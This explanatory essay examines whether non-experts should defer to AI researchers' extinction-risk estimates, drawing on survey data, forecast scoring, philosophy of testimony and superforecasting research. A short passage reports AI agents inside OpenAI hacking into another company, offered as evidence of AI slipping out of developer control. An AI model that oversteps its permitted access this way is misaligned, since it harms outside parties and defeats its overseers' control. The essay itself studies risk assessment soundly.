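# Relying on expert opinion about technology risks that cannot be tested

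## What it means to rely on experts about a risk that cannot be tested

Some technology risks have no track record and cannot be tested safely. The most prominent current example is human extinction caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Severe nuclear accidents and hypothetical disasters at particle colliders raised the same difficulty earlier. Because nobody can measure such a risk directly, governments, journalists and ordinary readers ask specialists to estimate its probability. Doing this in a structured way is called expert elicitation. People disagree about how far to believe the resulting numbers, and their arguments draw on survey research, the statistics of forecasting and the philosophy of testimony.

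The best-known estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the December 2024 round, the median answer was 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reported the results when they came out in September 2026. Individual answers varied widely, and the commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for that round as 1%, 10% and 25%. In an earlier round, researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

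Hanania writes that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here the field agrees on nothing. He asks what a non-expert is supposed to do, who still has to decide whether to believe the 10% figure, adjust it up or down, or ignore it.

The survey's 10% is also easy to confuse with other figures that look the same. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* appeared in September 2026, the same month as the survey results, but its 10% came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger's own estimate was that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is above 10%. The survey question in its general form has no deadline and also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

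### What makes a risk hard to test

Here, a risk is hard to test when there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency, nobody can safely run an experiment on it, forecasters get no feedback, and the event might leave nobody alive to check the forecast. Extinction from AI has all four of these features, while many other risks have one or two.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash by counting crashes and dividing by the distance driven. AI has never caused human extinction, but that is little evidence of what the systems people worry about would do, because no such system has existed.

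Experiments also fail, because extinction can't be tried on a small, reversible scale, the way a drug company can give a new compound to a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. Developers can test some steps in the argument for catastrophe, and accidents sometimes provide evidence too. The L.A. Times reported that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Such an event is evidence about whether AI systems slip out of their developers' control, which is one step in the argument, but there is no accepted method for deriving the probability of catastrophe from it.

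Weather forecasters become good through feedback. They learn the next morning whether it rained, and over thousands of mornings they correct themselves. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction over a century at 5% will probably die before anyone can tell her how she did. She may spend her career getting better at building AI systems without getting any practice at this kind of forecast.

If humanity goes extinct, the people who gave high probabilities will have been closer to the truth, but nobody will be left to score their forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time concrete evidence exists, it may be too late. They add that governments must set priorities, and that they give little attention to alien invasion. Being unable to test for a danger is not a reason to think it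 is large.

A forecast can also depend on how the forecaster expects people to react to the risk. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasts account for a future ban or severe restrictions on the technology. If so, a forecaster who gives 1% could believe that advanced AI is safe, or that it is dangerous but governments will step in. Those beliefs support nearly opposite policies, and the number alone doesn't show which one the forecaster holds.

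### Deference

To defer is to adopt someone else's judgement without checking their reasons, because they are better placed to know. A patient defers when she accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan, but not when she follows the radiologist's explanation until she can see the fracture for herself, even though she ends up with the same belief either way. Deference can also be partial. Someone who would have guessed 2% unaided, and who averages that with the researchers' 10%, arrives at 6%.

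The patient can trust the radiologist without knowing any radiology, because other radiologists agree and surgery later shows who was right. Forecasts of human extinction from AI cannot be checked this way, and the survey answers show that the researchers disagree. The only remaining reason to trust them is their familiarity with the technology, and it is unclear how much that helps them forecast extinction.

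Asking a chatbot for a second opinion does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of surveyed researchers, and cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgements. They probably reflect training data, including published expert polls, so a reader who uses a language model to check the survey may only be given the survey's own results.

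### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a calibrated person gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts, so nobody can say whether a single forecast of 10% is calibrated.

Calibration is also different from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which statisticians call discrimination. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "100%" on 30 of the days and "0%" on the other 70. She is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, but she is overconfident, because it rains on only 24 of the 30 days she called certain and on 6 of the 70 she ruled out.

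The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score for one forecast is

(*p* − *y*)²

and lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. The score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating what she actually believes. Over the hundred days the man who always says 30% averages 0.21 and his overconfident colleague averages 0.12, so she wins.

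*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions with known answers, warns that a forecaster who is good at telling which events are more likely can score well while being overconfident. The paper therefore also computes a calibration error. It sorts forecasts into ten bands by stated probability, takes the gap in each band between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. The constant forecaster's calibration error is 0 and his colleague's is 0.12. According to the paper, calibration matters because a decision that weighs a probability against costs depends on the probability itself being right. Decisions about extinction risk are of that kind. Someone who ranks dangers in the correct order could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability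 of every one of them, and an error that large may change whether an expensive precaution seems worth taking.

The Brier score has particular trouble with rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event whose true probability is 10%. Their expected scores are 0.1000 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score, even though any occurrence would prove him wrong. The Brier score measures only squared difference, and 0% is nearer to 10% than 25% is. For a catastrophe, though, mistaking a one-in-ten chance for an impossibility is plainly the worse error. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, penalises that error without limit.

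Averaging scores across questions makes it harder to judge how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* expects a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), where lower is better. That is 0.25 on coin-toss questions and only 0.0475 on events with a 5% base rate, which leaves little room for improvement on the rare events. In the paper's example, a test contains fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no special skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, with no skill on the rare events beyond knowing the base rate but some skill on the coin tosses (0.15 instead of 0.25), averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the same person's forecasts of 1% or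 10% are reliable.

### Why one forecast of catastrophe is nearly unscoreable

Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%. An observer assumes that one of the figures is correct and gives them even odds. The century then passes without a catastrophe, an outcome to which the first person gave a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% figure by 0.99/0.90, which is 1.1. After the full century, the observer's confidence in that figure has risen from 50% to only a little over 52%.

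If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it does not occur, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. If it does occur, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1 in favour of the person who said 10%, but this would be informative only if there were survivors.

Repetition would solve this. Suppose the two people had rated 32 independent dangers of the same sort, one putting each at 1% and the other at 10%. If none came to pass, the odds would favor the lower estimate by more than 20 to 1. Humanity has only one such case, unlike an insurer, which has thousands. The early years of the century don't help much either, because if both people spread their risk evenly over it, a decade without a catastrophe shifts the odds only to about 1.01 to 1.

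Researchers have looked for substitutes that they can score sooner. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, in the hope that doing this well required understanding the other side's position. Organisers can check those predictions at once, but this tests knowledge of other people's opinions, and participants could predict one another perfectly while all being wrong about the risk.

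### Three questions behind one number

The statement "Experts put the risk at 10%" conflates three questions: what experts believe, whether they are reliable on this matter, and what a non-expert should believe as a result.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys capture the beliefs of people who know the technical work at first hand, but lists known weaknesses, including skewed samples and answers that change with the wording. Better surveys can reduce these faults. Even if every researcher answered a survey and understood it in the same way, however, the results would establish only what researchers think.

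A survey can measure expert opinion well without showing that the opinion is reliable. Reliability depends on things a survey does not measure, such as how similar forecasts turned out and whether skill at building a technology carries over to predicting its effects. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of ESPAI, defends the survey at length against charges of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, but then writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She would treat them as rough estimates, and often as a reason to do more dedicated analysis urgently rather than to act on the exact figures.

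What a non-expert should believe depends on both answers, what she believed before, and her other evidence. Even unreliable estimates can give her reason to change her mind. Grace notes that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which, if true, would be a strong reason for the public to worry less. The survey disproves that assumption even if every number in it is badly off. But if the numbers are that unreliable, she can't use them to judge whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%.

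She may not need to know. Another commenter on Hanania's essay argued that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, an effort to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for those two figures if the effort is affordable, but it is much less obvious for 0.001% and 10%. Figures as low as 0.001% matter because, as the AI Impacts page acknowledges, some critics suspect that respondents unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something thousands of times smaller.

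Some people think non-experts should give weight to specialists' opinions, because AI researchers know the systems better than outsiders do. Grace argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses that policy would otherwise be based on.

Others prefer forecasters with a measured record, especially superforecasters, generalists who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. A Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr relayed in September 2026 leans toward this view. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and treats the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an answer. In these surveys, the institute collects numerical forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and tracks their accuracy over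 time.

Still others would judge the experts' arguments rather than their probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. On that view, a reader should examine the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate of 10% before asking how many experts share it.

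## The case for giving weight to specialists

Educated people get almost everything they believe about the world from others. The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Some evidence, such as that for relativity, may always be beyond him because he failed to master freshman calculus.

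Hardwig argues that if it were irrational to believe something on an expert's word, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he finds paradoxical. He concludes that a layperson can also be justified in believing a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Her evidence shows that the expert knows what he is talking about, but it adds nothing to the case for the claim itself.

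Hardwig concludes that refusing to defer is often less rational than deferring. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Hardwig applies this even to a patient whose doctors disagree. Her problem is hard, but he thinks she shouldn't solve it by reading up on her illness and diagnosing herself.

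Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. An estimate of extinction risk from AI draws on computer science, economics and military affairs, among other subjects, so anyone who makes one is a layperson in much of the relevant material.

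Hardwig's case for deferring to experts has conditions. A chain of people trusting other people must end with someone who has the evidence. Experts earn their authority through long and systematic inquiry, and only on questions that such inquiry helps to answer. AI researchers plainly meet this standard on how their systems work, but it is much less clear that they meet it on extinction. In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' ESPAI survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median extinction-or-disempowerment risk of 5%, the same as the whole group, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Either the casual guesses were about right or further thought doesn't help much. If further thought doesn't help much,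 Hardwig's argument gives little reason to defer to AI researchers on this question.

He also allows a layperson to refuse to defer when she has reason to think an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He concedes that when experts are divided, she has no way to decide whom to believe unless she can rank them.

### What full deference would require

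The philosopher Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives deference a precise form. Let *P* stand for a reader's probabilities, *P′* for her adviser's, and *H* for some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The reader treats the adviser as an expert if, whatever *P′* turns out to be,

*P*(*H* | the adviser has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*)

A reader who learns that the adviser's probability is *x* adopts *x* as her own probability. Most people treat a weather forecaster this way. If the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, they also put it at 60%.

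This involves trusting the forecaster's information and also her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. Elga pulls the two apart with a pair of examples. A forecaster who is dead drunk may have excellent data and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sober forecaster may reason perfectly but not know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. She says 5%, and the person doing the seeding would be foolish to agree. He should believe what she would believe if he told her about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one trusts in this second way a guru, and the rule becomes

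*P*(*H* | the adviser has *P′*) = *P′*(*H* | *X*)

where *X* is whatever the reader knows and the adviser doesn't.

In an example with invented figures, an AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 4% if governments severely restrict the technology and 12% if they don't. She thinks there is a 25% chance that they will, so her overall estimate is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12%, or 10%. A minister who trusts her judgement completely but knows that severe restrictions are certain should adopt 4%, because her 10% allows for a possibility he can rule out.

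AI researchers know more than most people about how developers train AI systems and where those systems fail. If that is their only advantage, a reader should ask them what they know but be wary of the probability they derive from it. She has reason to adopt their 10% estimate of the risk of extinction only if they are also good at turning what they know into a probability. A survey that collects probabilities without reasons is therefore most useful to people who already trust the researchers' judgement.

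Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even towards good advisers. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. A reader may likewise discount a researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 0% or 100%. This exception is easy to abuse, though, because readers judge what is absurd by their own opinions. Someone who finds extinction from AI as absurd as a rain of eggplants could use it to dismiss nearly every answer in the survey.

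Elga defends giving equal weight to one's own opinion and that of an adviser who is merely as good a judge. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure that he was right, then after many such disagreements he could conclude that he was much the better judge, without ever learning which horse had won any of the races. Elga calls this absurd. A reader who disagrees with AI researchers about extinction therefore can't count the disagreement itself as evidence that they are biased or careless. She needs a separate reason to think so, one she could have given before working out her own view of the risk.

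Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related matters, so even after setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to get that question right. Disputes about AI also involve related disagreements. A reader may well believe that researchers overrate how fast AI is improving, or how much intelligence alone can achieve, which already gives her grounds for discounting their extinction estimates. Two readers can therefore both follow Elga's rule and reach very different conclusions because they rated the researchers differently at the start. Elga doesn't explain how to rate them, which he considers a huge and difficult matter that varies from field to field.

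### How a novice might choose whom to trust

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments the two experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are hard to use directly, because a novice often can't tell whether the technical premises are true. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more, although a fluent speaker can create the same impression. With AI, a novice can judge part of the argument better than usual. Whether a training method can leave a system with hidden goals is a technical question, but a well-informed citizen may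 judge as well as any programmer whether rival companies would slow down for safety. None of this helps a novice with the survey, because the respondents gave figures on the extinction question without arguing for them.

A novice can safely draw only one clear conclusion from expert agreement, that the field does not dismiss the risk. By the quartiles Hanania reports, at least three quarters of the respondents in December 2024 put it at 1% or higher. She can't settle on a figure by counting experts, and Goldman warns that the number who agree means less than it seems to when experts copy one another. In his example, a guru's slavish followers add nothing to the guru's own word.

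Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to check. ESPAI's respondents had all published, and so had shown other specialists that they could do AI research. On Goldman's account, established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and basic facts of a discipline. But reviewers at a machine-learning conference don't assess how well an author can predict what governments will do or whether a new technology will get out of hand, so the respondents' credentials, though real, are in a different subject.

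To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests could bias AI experts in either direction. Employees of AI companies would lose money if governments restricted their products, while researchers who specialise in catastrophic risk may depend on funders who think the risk is serious. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 respondents in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%, so the worry does not come only from outside the companies. Goldman thinks a bias that an entire field shares is much harder for a novice to detect. For example, AI researchers might all overestimate how powerful their technology will become, which would inflate both their hopes and their fears.

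Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Ordinary people can therefore identify experts by checking their past predictions. Researchers' predictions about AI progress can be checked this way, but their predictions of extinction cannot, so novices lack this evidence for judging those.

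### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) goes further than Hardwig or Elga. Lewis argues that, in virtually all cases, the opinions of people at least as well placed to know should dominate what one believes. He adds that one's own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally well-placed person.

Lewis's main argument uses two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's probability is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A bystander, Oliver, knows these two figures and nothing about trees. He has no reason to favour either person, so he says 0.6. Over ten thousand such arguments, he would make smaller errors by averaging than by leaning towards one side. Lewis asks why Adam should do anything different. Adam can say that Beatrice is missing something about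 the leaves, but she can say the same of him, and each is as likely as the other to be right. Adam's reasoning has already gone into his 0.8, so if he leans towards that figure after averaging, he counts his reasoning twice.

If people's guesses scatter around the true value and their errors are unrelated, averaging the guesses divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people. The average of ten people's guesses is about three times as accurate as one person's guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

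Specialists' opinions should usually get more than equal weight. Lewis compares specialists to an atomic clock and the layperson to a sundial. Someone who can read the atomic clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial, and shouldn't set her watch to a time halfway between the two.

If everyone follows this advice, some opinions can be counted twice. Suppose Adam's estimate is 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie would each say 0.4 unaided. Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing Adam. If Charlie then averages his own estimate with theirs, he gets 0.6, although the three original estimates average only 0.53, because Adam's opinion has influenced him both directly and through Beatrice. Lewis suggests that people report how the evidence looks to them and keep their adjusted belief for their own use. A survey answer of 10% could be either a researcher's own reading of the evidence or an adjusted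 belief. If many researchers have already moved towards what they think their colleagues believe, the survey contains fewer independent opinions than respondents.

Lewis's working rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne reaches a similar conclusion about divided experts in his book *Knowing Our Limits*. He argues that amateurs can easily find evidence that they are poor judges of which side is more reliable.

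On a yes-or-no matter, that advice leaves a person with no opinion. It is more useful when experts disagree about a probability, so Hanania's verdict that the field agrees on nothing seems too strong. The middle half of the respondents in December 2024 gave answers between 1% and 25%. They disagree enormously about how much precaution is justified, but they all think extinction or permanent disempowerment is possible and less likely than not. A modest reader would have to give up any confidence that the danger is negligible or that humanity is doomed.

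AI is a somewhat awkward subject for Lewis. In the discussion beneath his essay, he argues that the rationalists, an online community that often disputes expert opinion, have a poor record when they do, but he allows them "one big win" on AI. Presumably he means that they took the dangers seriously before most academics did. If so, a reader who had deferred to the field in those years would have been slower to notice the risk that the surveys now cover.

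### Why survey people whose forecasts may be poor

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, makes a more limited case by giving two reasons for asking the researchers. Her case holds even for a reader who thinks the researchers are bad forecasters.

The survey answers refute the common assumption that nobody in the field is worried. Because that assumption is about what researchers believe, their honest answers can refute it even if they are bad at forecasting. Grace argues that, without this assumption, there is a case for investigating the danger seriously. This is the easiest use of the survey to defend, although it does not show whether the researchers' worry is justified.

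Her other reason is that when governments decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully, they can't avoid guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes down a figure. She would therefore rather have the researchers' rough guesses than rely on whichever official is making the decision. She also points out that when researchers disagree so widely, the average researcher must be fairly inaccurate, but that this doesn't show how good their combined judgement is.

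The comparison with officials is modest and seems right. An official who ignores the survey still relies on somebody's hunch, probably his own. But Grace's argument shows only that researchers' estimates are better than unexamined ones. If another group could make better estimates, the same argument would be a reason to ask that group.

### Builders and forecasters

The main objection is that people skilled at building a technology may not be skilled at foreseeing what it will do to society. One commenter on Lewis's essay offers himself as an example. He owned a company that made software for writing musical scores and was one of a handful of world experts in that business. Yet he had hardly seen a rival product, and he knew less than many amateurs about other kinds of music software. Similarly, an AI researcher may know one training method deeply but have no particular knowledge of arms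 races, regulation or how institutions fail.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues more broadly against relying on experts. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices', or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. If this applied to AI, there would be no reason to prefer a researcher's estimate of extinction risk to a taxi driver's. The claim fails as a general rule, because astronomers can predict eclipses and novices can't. But astronomers have a reliable theory and centuries of feedback, which forecasters of human extinction lack.

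A defender of deference can reply that the experts' faults don't make a layperson's judgment any better. The commenter with the software company concedes that none of his criticisms shows an amateur to be better than some smaller set of experts who have taken them into account. This reply works against a layperson who rejects the survey in favor of her own confident opinion, but it is weaker against one who concludes that nobody knows, because she doesn't claim to judge better than the experts.

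The more persuasive reply is to defer on the parts of the question that researchers understand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher gives an 80% chance that AI will surpass human abilities, a 25% chance that developers will then fail to keep it under control, and a 50% chance that such a failure will end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the three gives an overall risk of 10%. The first two figures depend heavily on how AI systems work, so a reader has good reason to take the researcher's word for much of what goes into them. The third depends more on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond, which the researcher has no obvious advantage in predicting. A reader who accepts the first two figures but puts the third at 10% gives the researcher's opinion a great deal of weight and still arrives at an overall risk of only 2%.

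ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment asks only for the final probability, so a reader can't tell how much of any answer comes from technical knowledge rather than guesses about politics. To defer to the researchers only on technical matters, she would need their estimates for the separate steps and someone else to trust about the rest.

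## The case for preferring forecasters with a measured record

Forecasters with a measured record are the obvious people to ask about the parts of the question where AI researchers have no special skill. Some people would prefer them on the whole question, because readers want an accurate probability and superforecasters have shown that they can give one. The choice between them and specialists would matter little if knowing a subject reliably made people good at forecasting it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing whether it does, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

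### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and asked them about matters both inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives an example in which the outcomes are GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Ratings of 2, 5 and 3 would mean probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

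A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, gives the total as 82,361 predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives it as about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than chance, meaning worse than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. All did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that the current trend in a country would continue, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than outside them, but they were very sure of themselves. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening happened anyway. This is a reason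 to doubt a specialist who calls a disaster practically impossible, as well as one who predicts it.

In his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that although the experts forecast badly, others did worse. Some knowledge improved forecasts, but further specialisation added little.

The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explained events with a single theory and applied it confidently to new subjects, while foxes combined ideas from many sources and doubted their own ability to predict. The foxes were more accurate, though statistical models beat both groups. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range forecasts and tended to predict too much change. A researcher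 who expects AI to overturn everything and a sceptic who dismisses every new danger as another technology panic may both be applying one theory too confidently, as the hedgehogs did.

### The intelligence community's tournament

Tetlock had not seen his experts at their best, because he had promised them anonymity and nobody publicly won or lost. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tougher test from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which relied on thousands of volunteers.

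After the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental groups, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of twelve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives second-year Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. Each score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

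| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer a probability of about 52% scores 0.46, and one who gives it about 65% scores 0.25.

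If the first-year winners had merely been lucky, their scores as a group should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% if only luck were involved. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. Some individuals therefore did slip, and working in an elite team may have improved the others enough to hide this decline in the group's scores. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the flattering label of "superforecaster".

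Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report a cleaner test, which excludes the elite teams, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. They ranked the remaining forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, then followed the best hundred and the worst hundred through the other 174. The gap between the two groups averaged about half a standard deviation and lasted for the whole two years. Luck could not have sustained it for that long, so some people are better than others at forecasting world events, at least over months.

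### Did they beat the intelligence analysts?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The figure goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. The blurb of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* makes the same claim without the number.

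Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, they concede that nobody has directly comparable data. The available evidence is an IARPA study of 139 questions from the tournament's third year. It found that the project's best method of combining forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than an internal prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on outcomes. The method included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

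The comparison therefore mixes the forecasters' skill with the method used to combine their forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, separates the two as far as the data allow. When the project's volunteers also traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, but the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. A commenter on the review adds that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties, since an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been guessing the price of the rouble.

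Few other studies compare forecasters with experts. The best one in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished study, found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. It is still impressive that volunteers matched analysts who had secret information. But these results don't show that superforecasters generally beat experts, so that claim can't justify preferring them to AI researchers.

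### The habits behind the scores

If the forecasters' advantage came from methods that other people can copy, a reader could judge whether those methods suit a question about extinction. Tetlock and Mellers gave some randomly chosen volunteers a probability lesson lasting less than an hour. According to Kokotajlo, the lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the untrained group.

The lesson told forecasters to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. For example, a forecaster estimating whether a president will lose power this year first finds out how often presidents in similar countries lose power in any year, and then considers specifics such as protests in the capital. Tetlock calls the first step the outside view and the second the inside view. When forecasters labelled the principles they had used, comparison with similar cases was the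 only one associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo suspects that this result may overstate the method's benefit, because questions with good precedents may be easier to forecast.

Good forecasters also revised their numbers often. In the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, frequent updating had the strongest correlation with accuracy of anything they measured, at 0.49, compared with 0.23 for a test of pattern recognition. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since someone who returns to a question just before it closes has more recent news. Tetlock advises making many small revisions and an occasional large one. But revisions can be too small, and Tetlock and colleagues report that underreacting to news was a bigger problem in the tournament than overreacting.

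Superforecasters also average forecasts from different people. Kokotajlo says they also often make a separate forecast from each of several sets of precedents and combine the results.

Forecasters who scored better on tests of current affairs were also more accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.22, the same as for intelligence. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Someone who had read only the headlines might have expected recognition, but a forecaster familiar with the institution would have known how easily members can delay a vote.

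### How base rates produce low estimates

Applied to a catastrophe that has never happened, these habits nearly always give a small number. Modern humans have lived through something like 3,000 centuries, and none of them ended in extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of an event on the next trial, after *n* trials without it, at

1/(*n* + 2)

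With *n* = 3,000, that is about 0.03% for the coming century. A forecaster who starts there must then adjust for AI, which earlier centuries didn't have. If she judges the evidence about AI to be thirty times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, her estimate rises only to about 1%, even though few pieces of evidence are that strong. To reach the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, she would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for extinction.

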